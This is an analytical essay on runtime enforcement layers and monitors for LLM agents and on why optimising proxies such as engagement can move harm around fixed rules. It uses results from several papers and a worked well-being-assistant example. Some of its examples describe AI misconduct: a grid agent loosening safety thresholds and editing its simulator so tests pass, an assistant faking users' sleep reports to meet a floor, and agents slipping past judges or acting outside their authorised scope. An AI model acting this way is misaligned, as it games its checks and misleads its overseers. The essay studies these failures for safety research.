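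A refusal can also make the agent's next proposal easier to interpret. In another of Ray's examples, a judge gives 40% of an agent's first proposals a high risk score and the rest a low one. Of the high-scoring proposals, 80% are violations, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. If the layer blocks the first proposal, the agent makes one more, and the judge gives every second proposal the same score. But the second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first scored high, and only 2% of the time if the first scored low.

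A layer should treat a proposal that follows a suspicious one differently from the same proposal made at the start, because it can then block fewer legitimate proposals. In an invented example, at most 5% of episodes may end in a violation. A layer that keeps a record of what it has blocked can meet this limit while blocking an average of 0.55 legitimate proposals per episode. A layer that uses only the current score and whether this is the first or second attempt has to block 0.86.

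### Checks that raised task success

Enforcement can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. The four small programs that Reddy and colleagues placed in front of an airline's booking software increased gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second experiment with three times as many runs, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

The checks turned silent errors into refusals that the agent could respond to. Most of the improvement came from tasks where a check rejected something. On those tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

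One check, which blocks cancellations that the airline's policy doesn't allow, accounted for most of the gain. All 161 of its rejections in an audit were correct. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one run in 16.

A block is especially likely to help with a task like this, because the booking should stay as it is and the agent only has to stop trying to cancel it. A refusal isn't enough when the agent has to find a permitted alternative. In another task, gpt-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

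The results with gpt-5.2 were similar but less certain. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. On three tasks where the checks rejected something, it did worse than it had without them. Similar checks did not help in a simulated shop whose software already refused forbidden requests. The agent completed 37 of 64 runs with the checks and 40 without them, largely because a programming error blocked corrected requests that the shop would have accepted.

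Reddy and colleagues judged each run by the final state of the database, so these figures are not safe success rates. An agent that skipped an identity check but made the right change could count as successful, whereas Sah and colleagues would have counted the same run as unsafe. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of the block from the effect of the explanation. An agent might benefit from being told the relevant rule even if nothing had stopped it.

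### Generating a permitted action instead

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing its request. For example, an agent may open a customer's order only after looking up the customer by email and confirming that the order belongs to that person.

In one test, a customer wanted to return a camera and gave the order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges another model's output, immediately opened the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer. With Agent-C, a solver first checks whether adding the proposed request to the trace would break a rule. If so, the model tries again, with a penalty that makes the forbidden request less likely, until it produces a compliant one or runs out of attempts.

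With an open model, Agent-C can have the model replace a single word or value in the request. This requires probabilities that commercial providers don't reveal, so their models have to generate a whole new request.

The layer keeps drawing on other actions to which the model already assigns high probability, so the agent doesn't have to work out a new plan from an error message. Kamath and colleagues report that conformance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The gain was larger for a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, which completed 53.3% of shop tasks with Agent-C, compared with 25.5% without a guardrail and 37.4% with AgentSpec.

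Conformance of 100% is what the design guarantees as long as the rules are right, so the increase in completed tasks is more informative.

Sometimes no permitted action gives the user what they want. In another test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, which the policy forbids. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions included the policy. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

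After blocking a request, Agent-C searches for the model's next most likely request that breaks no rule, and will execute it even if it is harmful.

### A verified plan to fall back on

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a plan before it begins. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation. The policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has checked that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. The model uses a small formal language to write a plan, which states which tool to call at each step and under what conditions.

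An automated program verifier then checks that every tool call will receive valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. If the draft doesn't check for flights already taken, the verifier reports the omission and the model repairs the plan. This happens before the agent calls any tools, so a mistake at this stage does no harm. If the plan still fails after eight repair attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

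The agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. If the customer booked 26 hours ago, for example, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears. The agent can still propose a cancellation, but a separate monitor blocks it, and the flowchart shows the remaining step, which is to tell the customer that the policy doesn't allow it. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent therefore still has a next step that the verifier has already checked.

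A plan can also include duties that a layer can't enforce by blocking. One rule requires an agent that writes a file to read it back later. The verifier checks that every successful path includes the reading step, and Soteria checks for unfinished duties at the end.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. It recorded no violations, and its average safe success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative for each model and benchmark. The results varied between the airline tasks and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that involve files, documents and a computer's command line:

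| Model | Airline: completed safely, no guardrail | Airline: completed safely, Soteria | Toolathlon: completed, no guardrail, violations ignored | Toolathlon: completed safely, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 60.0% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% | 62.0% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 88.0% | 30.2% | 18.6% |

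Soteria's advantage on the airline tasks is large for every model. On Toolathlon, the two Claude models completed fewer tasks in total with Soteria than without a guardrail. They still completed more tasks safely, because most of their successes without a guardrail involved a rule violation. Soteria therefore doesn't entirely remove the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

A further experiment gave agents a verified plan and ran them with and without the monitor. Without it, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the airline tasks, but only 38% safely. With it, the model still completed 62%, all safely. For GPT-5.4-mini, adding the monitor raised completed tasks from 54% to 60%, again with no violations. In these tests, blocking turned unsafe successes into safe ones, as Sah and colleagues had hoped their verifier would. The experiment did not test the monitor without a plan, so it can't show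 how much the plan helped agents recover from a block.

The formal rules took a few hours to prepare for each benchmark, and people checked them by hand. According to He and colleagues, they corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results, so the evaluation doesn't show how well their first version would have worked. The same rules also define what counts as a violation, so the totals leave out any harmful action the rules don't cover. In conversations, Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies, which increased the cost per airline task from 3 to 12.5 cents for GPT-5.4-mini. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, Soteria was cheaper than running without a guardrail for all four models.

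### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues gave their lowest certainty rating, Very Low, to both the verifier tax and the finding that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains, for which they cite Agent-C and AgentSpec. The rating, adapted from the GRADE system used in medicine, means that larger and better studies would probably produce substantially different figures. They gave it to the verifier tax because the study had limitations, covered a narrow domain and has not been replicated.

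Their systematic search ended in May 2026, so the ratings don't reflect Soteria, Ray's reruns or the airline checks. One problem they list as unsolved, which Soteria partly solves, is how to give an agent a compliant alternative to a whole section of its plan after a violation.

They also overstate the verifier tax. In their summary, they say that enforcement reduces the safe success rate and that agents look for other unsafe routes once a monitor has blocked them. Sah and colleagues' experiment did not show that the rate fell or that blocks pushed agents onto unsafe routes.

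Dantas and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why blocking might make agents perform worse. If a model has rarely encountered refusals in training, a block puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make a mistake. That mistake leads to another unfamiliar situation, and so on. In theoretical work on imitation learning, the number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task could quadruple the mistakes rather than double them. None of the studies in their review tests this explanation. If it is correct, training agents on examples of refusals and good recoveries should help.

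Most of the failures in these experiments seem to come from limited ability, as when an agent repeats a rejected request, makes up a customer or runs out of turns. More capable agents may find better ways to comply with a rule, but also better ways to get around it. In 2026, AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. The agents' model parameters were also fixed during the experiments, so the agents could not learn over thousands of tasks which proposals get through.

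## Why would optimisation move the harm to what the invariants leave out?

Continued training gives an agent months to find a way around a rule. Suppose the makers of the well-being assistant keep training it on engagement while the enforcement layer runs. The model earns a reward when a notification brings someone back to the app, which a blocked notification cannot do. Training therefore makes the model more likely to propose whatever is both permitted and engaging, even if it has no plan to evade the rules.

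This explains why the model would come to use the gaps in the rules, but some of those gaps might be harmless. The argument that using the gaps causes harm depends on scarcity. For example, an hour in the app is an hour the user can't spend asleep or with friends.

### A model with missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of numbers, called attributes, each measuring something that people value. The model has five parts:

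- The true utility *U*(*s*) of a state *s* is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Raising any attribute therefore uses up some of a shared resource.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.
- The system changes the state gradually, always staying feasible, until the proxy gets as high as it can.

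One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens when the proxy is any other pair of attributes.

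If no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is a simple sum, maximising the proxy lowers the total across all four attributes from a possible 20 to about 14.1. The best feasible state has 5 of each attribute, whereas the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are both about 7.07 and the other two are zero.

According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, if the state settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. Suppose the system has settled while sleep, a missing attribute, is still above its lower bound. Reducing sleep slightly would free some of the resource without changing the proxy, and spending that resource on engagement would raise the proxy. The proxy could therefore still rise, which contradicts the assumption that the system had settled. Optimisation reduces sleep only because sleep uses a resource that could go to engagement.

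Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this final state need not be bad. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Choose any level of utility *u*, however low. Optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or below if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the set of states that reach that level and satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level.
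- At least one missing attribute has a low enough lower bound.

The proof extends the earlier argument. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy value among the states worth at least *u*. If the missing attribute's lower bound is low enough, the system can reduce that attribute a little more and raise the proxy further. The highest proxy value overall therefore belongs to a state worth less than *u*.

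For example, compactness holds when utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, the returns to each attribute diminish towards zero, and the cost per unit of each attribute never becomes negligible. An enforcement layer can't change how people value things, but it might raise the lower bounds.

### Invariants as floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not discuss enforcement layers, so what follows is an interpretation of their model. A floor is an invariant that keeps a quantity at or above a set level. In the model, a floor replaces an attribute's lower bound with a higher one, and the first theorem still applies. A missing attribute with a floor ends exactly at its floor, while one without a floor falls to its natural minimum.

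Suppose a user has twelve units of time and attention to divide among engagement, sleep and friendships, and the assistant can fully determine the division. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so the first unit of each adds more than the tenth. The last column shows the results if the true value is the product of the three instead.

| Division | Engagement | Sleep | Friendships | Sum of square roots | Product |
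|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 | 64 |
| Engagement maximised, no floors | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |
| Engagement maximised, sleep floor of 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 4.73 | 0 |
| Engagement maximised, floors of 3 on both | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5.91 | 54 |

Without floors, the optimiser puts everything into engagement, because only engagement counts towards the proxy. The twelfth unit of engagement adds only 0.15 to the true value, whereas a first unit of sleep would add 1.

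With the sum of square roots, the sleep floor recovers half of the loss. Adding a floor on friendships recovers nearly all of it, although both floors are below the ideal level of 4. Rough floors can therefore protect most of the value if they cover everything that matters.

If well-being is the product of its attributes, the sleep floor recovers nothing, because a life without friendships has no value however well the person sleeps. The harm from leaving out an attribute depends on how far other good things can make up for its loss, and people disagree about how far they can in the case of well-being.

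A floor can also move harm from one attribute to another. Suppose the makers want only nine units of engagement. The optimiser's objective doesn't depend on how the other three are divided, so without a floor it might leave 1.5 each for sleep and friendships, for a total value of 5.45. The sleep floor requires all three to go to sleep, which leaves none for friendships and gives a total value of 4.73. The floor protects the user against losing all her sleep but guarantees that she loses her friendships.

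So far the layer has used the user's actual sleep. Suppose instead that it relies on her reports, and that one unit spent on influencing those reports adds 3 to reported sleep. For example, the assistant might ask how she slept with the answer "Well" already filled in. The optimiser can then meet the floor by spending one unit on the reports and eleven on engagement. She gets no sleep, and the value falls to 3.32. This is worse than having no floor, because the unit spent on influencing her reports does her no good.

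The outcome depends on which route takes less effort. If a unit of influence added only 0.5 to reported sleep, faking three units of sleep would take six units of influence, so the optimiser would let her sleep.

A real assistant and its layer control much less of a person's day than this. The layer can enforce quiet hours but can't make anyone sleep.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The same problem arises when the options are separate actions instead of quantities. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, explains that when designers forbid the option a system ranks highest, the system may next choose a very similar option that only just avoids the rule.

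In its example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. The AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to consider giving them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, and it turns to cocaine. They add the other prohibited drugs, and it considers developing a new one. They penalise it for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, and finally to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. After a fix, the AI may behave well until it becomes capable of something that the penalties don't cover.

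A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty but not a block. Blocking one option still leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. Suppose the well-being assistant's model predicts that 30% of users will open "Anna might be upset with you", 29% will open "Anna has been quiet lately" and 8% will open "Your weekly summary is ready". If a rule blocks the first message, the assistant sends the second, and the predicted open rate falls by one percentage point. The rule hardly helps the user, because the same worry makes people open either message about Anna. It would have helped the user much more if the weekly summary had been the next most engaging option.

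Some enforcement layers, such as Agent-C and shields that receive a ranked list, choose the substitute action themselves. This works well when the rules cover all the serious harms.

Arbital gives three conditions under which to expect this problem:

- The system searches for options that meet some criterion, so whatever made the blocked option attractive can make a similar one attractive too.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to be sure of having described all the similar options.
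- The designers can't specify exactly what they value in that domain.

Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition. A ban on playing in the centre is complete, because the board has only nine squares and anyone can check the rest. A cap on total daily spending is also hard to get around, because splitting a payment into smaller ones doesn't change the total. The wording of messages to a lonely person meets all three conditions.

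Arbital therefore recommends limiting an AI to approved kinds of strategy instead of banning known bad ones. A list of approved strategies works better for payments than for open conversation.

A critic commented that a design of the form "maximise this, except for these bad solutions" looked "totally doomed", and doubted that sensible people would build one. The disagreement was partly about future systems, and the reply to this comment predicted that advanced agents would still maximise something over a rich range of options. An assistant trained on engagement and then surrounded with prohibitions has the structure the critic expected people to avoid.

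### Goodhart's law applied to invariants

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the connection between a measure and a goal. The paper mostly discusses measures that someone tries to increase, but an invariant can fail in the same ways because it also uses something measurable in place of something that matters.

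Regressional failure comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. When the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a score two points above average means the goal is expected to be only one point above average. Suppose the makers test a hundred versions of the assistant and keep those whose users report an average well-being of at least 4 out of 10. Some versions will pass only because the survey happened to reach their users on a good day. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

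Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes a system beyond the conditions in which people observed the relationship. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for. The assistant's makers may have chosen a limit of three notifications when each took a minute of someone's evening. If training produces notifications that each start an hour-long conversation, the same limit permits three hours of conversation.

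Causal failure occurs when acting on a measure changes its relationship to the goal. A teacher who simply raises students' grades makes the grades useless as a measure of learning. An enforcement layer can have the same effect. Suppose people who receive few late notifications sleep well, but only because the assistant rarely messages phones that their owners have already put away. If the layer then stops late notifications for everyone, their number no longer distinguishes good sleepers from bad ones, and the change may not improve anyone's sleep.

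In adversarial failure, an agent's goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly invented story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. The influenced sleep reports are another example, since the assistant changes the measurement to satisfy a rule its makers imposed. So are messages that get past a judge because of a false claim that an administrator has approved them. A model can develop such tactics without a deliberate plan, because training reinforces whatever earned a reward.

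Exact enforcement prevents none of these failures, because they concern what the invariant measures.

### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

Designers could also try to improve the objective itself by describing what they value in more detail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information this would take for a very capable agent. In its model, the designer's true reward *r*\* gives each possible outcome a value. The agent maximises a proxy reward *r̂* and knows its environment well enough to find the best strategy for doing so. Marklund and colleagues call both rewards consequentialist because they depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.

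Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The contemporary value, *V*₀, is the best average result an agent can achieve without any information about its environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with untrained controls, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, *V̄*, is the average result when a very capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's. A superintelligent robot with a random objective, for example, might rearrange the world beyond recognition. In the cases that concern them, *V̄* is close to zero and *V*₀ is much higher. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold *V*† between the two.

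Under their theorem's assumptions, the agent's average performance can reach *V*† only if

*I*(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) · *D*(*V*† ‖ *V̄* + *σ̄*/2).

The left side is the information that the proxy contains about the true reward, in bits. On the right, *p* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, taken for the outcome where this chance is highest. The symbol *σ̄* is the standard deviation of performance under the unrelated objective. *D* is a measure of the difference between two probabilities:

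*D*(*x* ‖ *y*) = *x* log₂(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) log₂((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)).

The bound has two factors because the agent may be unable to bring about a safe outcome that the designer has identified, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If the agent can achieve each outcome with probability *p*, the designer needs roughly 1/*p* of them.

The formula alone doesn't make a safe objective impractical. With *V*† = 0.5 and *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 = 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than the size of many photographs. The claim that safety needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on much more extreme values. Marklund and colleagues give illustrative figures, not measurements, for an agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, because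 an outcome includes all the future requests, data and logs, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

In one example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and changes the simulator so the code still passes. This greatly increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An enforcement layer could forbid both changes. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually rule out any particular failure once they find it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

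Besides an agent that optimises perfectly, the theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The reward depends only on outcomes.
- The values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about any other.
- The set of results that the agent could bring about is independent of how valuable they are.

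Assuming that outcomes have independent values is especially unrealistic, since similar outcomes usually have similar values. A second theorem lets outcomes share a value within known groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound may remain just as large, because the outcomes in a group may be about equally hard to achieve in the same environments. This is doubtful for broad groups. For example, "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" covers so many outcomes that a capable agent could almost always achieve one.

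### Whether hard limits on actions fall under the theorem

The theorem concerns the information in a reward, so it doesn't automatically apply to a hard limit on actions. In the extreme case, the layer blocks every action by the grid agent. People go on running the grid as before, so the company keeps its contemporary value without anyone having to specify a safe objective.

This is possible because the layer breaks the last assumption on the list. If the agent can only leave things as they are, the outcomes still available are mostly tolerable. An outcome's availability is then some evidence that it is acceptable. The same is true if engineers design a layer around what they value and block the actions that tend to end badly.

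When the assumption fails, the theorem no longer shows that a safe objective needs so much information, but the system may still be unsafe. A few prohibitions might leave a very capable agent almost all of its options, good and bad, so its situation would be close to the one in the theorem. A short list of permitted actions would change its situation much more. This is an inference from the theorem's assumptions. Marklund and colleagues don't prove it, but they do show that limiting an agent's capabilities can help.

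Marklund and colleagues also note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising an objective while people use it, and the researchers leave the question of when it is safe to future work. So the theorem doesn't show that today's assistants will cause a catastrophe.

### Where the attribute model needs repair

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues on philosophical grounds that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail. In one example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, *x* + *y*. The feasible states satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and neither quantity can be negative. A system that maximises happiness ends with a true value of about 4.25. If it starts at *x* = *y* = 3, the value falls from 6, and the lower bound on beauty keeps it from falling further. If it starts at *x*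 = *y* = 2, the value rises from 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why optimisation does harm in one and good in the other.

Compactness is also too demanding, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail under such functions too.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem then implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. The twelve-unit example meets this condition when it starts with equal shares. The best division without any sleep gives six units each to engagement and friendships, and is worth 4.90, compared with 6 at the start.

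In the same example, floors can turn a loss into a gain. Suppose a user starts with two units of engagement and five each of sleep and friendships, worth 5.89. Maximising engagement without floors would still bring her down to 3.46, but with floors of 3 on both sleep and friendships she would end at 5.91, slightly better off than before. Someone who started with equal shares would end slightly worse off with the same floors.

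Neth also points out that a proxy need not be one of the things people value. A company might track engagement only because it tends to accompany something else. The first theorem still applies, because it requires only that the proxy rise with the attributes it includes. If engagement has no value of its own in the twelve-unit example, equal shares are worth 4.00. Maximising engagement instead yields a value of 0 without floors, 1.73 with the sleep floor and 3.46 with both floors.

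All these results describe where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there, so makers who stop early may never reach the harmful region. Other influences can also stop the optimiser driving an attribute to its minimum, as when a parent takes a teenager's phone away at ten. Neth accepts that lack of control may prevent failure but thinks it unwise to count on this.

### Proxies that mention everything

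Including every attribute in the proxy isn't enough either. Suppose the assistant's makers reward engagement plus one-tenth of sleep and one-tenth of friendships. A unit spent on engagement always adds more reward than one spent on sleep or friendships, so the optimiser still puts all twelve units into engagement. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the attribute model and gives a condition under which a proxy that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic.

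They also study a world with finitely many states, in which testing guarantees that an agent's values differ from human values in at most a share β of the states. They call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation, by any method, drives human value to its lowest level.

In their railway example, an agent sets two switches as two trains approach a junction. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The agent's values match people's for three of the four states, but it gives the crash a value of 1, so it chooses the only state it values incorrectly.

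Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever β is at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of states, so only exact agreement rules it out. If people consider *m* states perfect and use at least three different values, the threshold rises to (*m* + 1)/*N*. With 1,000 states, 50 of them perfect, the agent could be wrong about up to 5% of the states without any catastrophic proxy passing. The threshold is higher because the agent's values can't exceed 1. If it values even one perfect state correctly, that state ties with the disaster, and some methods of optimisation would choose the perfect state.

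These theorems show that a catastrophic proxy could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. In the railway example, one invariant solves the whole problem, because if a layer prevents the trains from both turning, the agent's values are correct for every remaining state. A rule against sending two trains onto the same stretch of track would work at larger junctions too, even though twenty switches have more than a million possible settings. A short rule can exclude a very large number of bad states when they share a simple feature, but nobody has such a rule for messages that make people anxious about their friendships.

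### When more optimisation still helps

Optimising an imperfect proxy can also go on improving the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, treat a proxy as the goal plus an error, and treat optimisation as selecting cases with higher and higher proxy scores. They distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the selected proxy scores rise |
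|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, which approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation tends to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The benign outcome occurs when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. If the goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, the average goal for scores above a high proxy threshold is about (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) times that threshold. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the average goal rises by about 0.8 for each point added to the threshold. If engagement measured benefit to users with this kind of error, selecting for more engagement would keep helping them.

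The same formula can give the opposite result when the error varies more than the goal. Suppose engagement is the sum of benefit and compulsion, and compulsion is strongest among people who benefit least. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, average benefit falls by 0.25 for each point added to the threshold.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case of the strong outcome in which very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur when the goal is low. The highest proxy scores come almost entirely from errors, and the average goal tends to zero. In their example, the goal falls even faster when extreme errors are rarer.

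Which case applies depends on how the error behaves at levels of engagement that the makers have not yet observed. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They consider the strong outcome a plausible default under heavy optimisation, because the favourable outcomes require narrow conditions. This is a judgement about real systems and does not follow from the formulas.

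One of Maier and colleagues' premises also weakens the case for expecting the worst. They stress that training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models, data and computing power are limited, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem assumes that the optimiser gets the proxy as high as it can go. A real assistant might stop well short of that and leave its users some sleep, even though no rule protects it. Its makers couldn't tell from the enforcement layer's log how much sleep was left, because it would record at most three notifications a day either way.

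## Can engagement replace well-being while every rule is kept?

In the twelve-unit example, an optimiser decides how a person divides her time. In practice, she opens the app herself and can close it when she likes. If people always did what was best for them, the hours they spent in an app would be good evidence of its value, and training on engagement would do little harm. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why inferring value from time spent can fail even for a company that only wants its users to be happy. The company can observe how long people stay, but not whether they are glad they did.

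### Impulse against deliberation

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest wishes someone would move it out of reach.

Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. One acts on impulse and responds only to the item on the screen. The other deliberates and looks ahead, and its preferences count as the person's real ones. The user goes through items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. Four numbers describe a session:

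- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberating user while she is still interested.
- *W* is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested in another.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to impulse so strongly that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

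At first the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W* to her. Then she has had enough, but impulse may still carry her to one more item with probability *p*, to a second with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of extra items is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*). Each costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases gives

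utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*),

time = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

with time counted in items. Raising *p* alone always lengthens the session and always makes the user worse off.

Suppose the well-being assistant can fill a session with science videos, quizzes or celebrity gossip. Let *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8 for all three.

| Content | *v* | *p* | Utility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
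| Science videos | 2 | 0.2 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| Quizzes | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 7.33 |
| Gossip | 1.5 | 0.9 | −6.50 | 14.00 |

A system that ranks by time picks gossip, the worst of the three for the user.

The figures in the gossip row describe someone who doesn't foresee how easily she gets hooked and stays whenever she is still interested. Deliberating users in the model do foresee it, so one who expects −6.5 never opens the app and spends no time on it. But even someone who foresees it can come across a video without looking for it, for example in a friend's message. She then leaves as soon as she is no longer acting on impulse, but she still watches ten gossip items on average and ends at about −4.6.

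The quiz example holds even for a user with perfect foresight. She gains slightly from the quizzes, so she visits, and the ranking places them above science videos that would have benefited her 28 times as much.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can adjust only *p*, the setting that maximises time leaves the user with zero utility. With *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, this happens at *p* = 5/6, when sessions last ten items. The company sees engagement rise steadily up to that point, but if it raises *p* further, the user quits altogether.

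Time spent can be a misleading measure of value even without impulse. A long series of instructional videos with *v* = 1.2, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0 takes ten items and is worth 2. A series with *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8 takes five items and is worth 5, because it teaches more directly.

### Four invariants applied to the example

A session cap is the most direct response. The layer can enforce it exactly, because showing an item is an effectful action that it can refuse. The table gives the utility and, in brackets, the time for a user who doesn't foresee getting hooked.

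| Content | No cap | Cap of ten items | Cap of five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science videos | 4.75 (5.25) | 4.25 (4.68) | 3.22 (3.50) |
| Quizzes | 0.17 (7.33) | 0.52 (6.18) | 0.86 (4.19) |
| Gossip | −6.50 (14.00) | −1.46 (8.15) | 0.36 (4.68) |

The cap excludes long sessions, and with a limit of five, gossip no longer harms the user on average. But gossip still takes the most time in every column, so the ranking still picks it, and the user gets 0.36 when she could have had 3.22. The stricter cap also shortens sessions she would have enjoyed.

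The second invariant forbids showing any content between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The alternative at night is sleep, so suppose *W* rises to 2. Science videos are then worth −0.5 and gossip −20.5, and the rule protects the user from both. But at 9 p.m. the assistant can still choose from the same three kinds of content, and the ranking hasn't changed.

A consent rule requires the user's agreement before the assistant chooses content for her. If she must agree to each kind of content and foresees its effects, she refuses the gossip, since −6.5 is worse than nothing, and accepts the quizzes, since 0.17 is better. Consent then protects her from a loss, but she can still miss most of what she could have gained. If she instead agreed once to "recommended content" when that meant science videos, her consent also covers gossip after the ranking changes.

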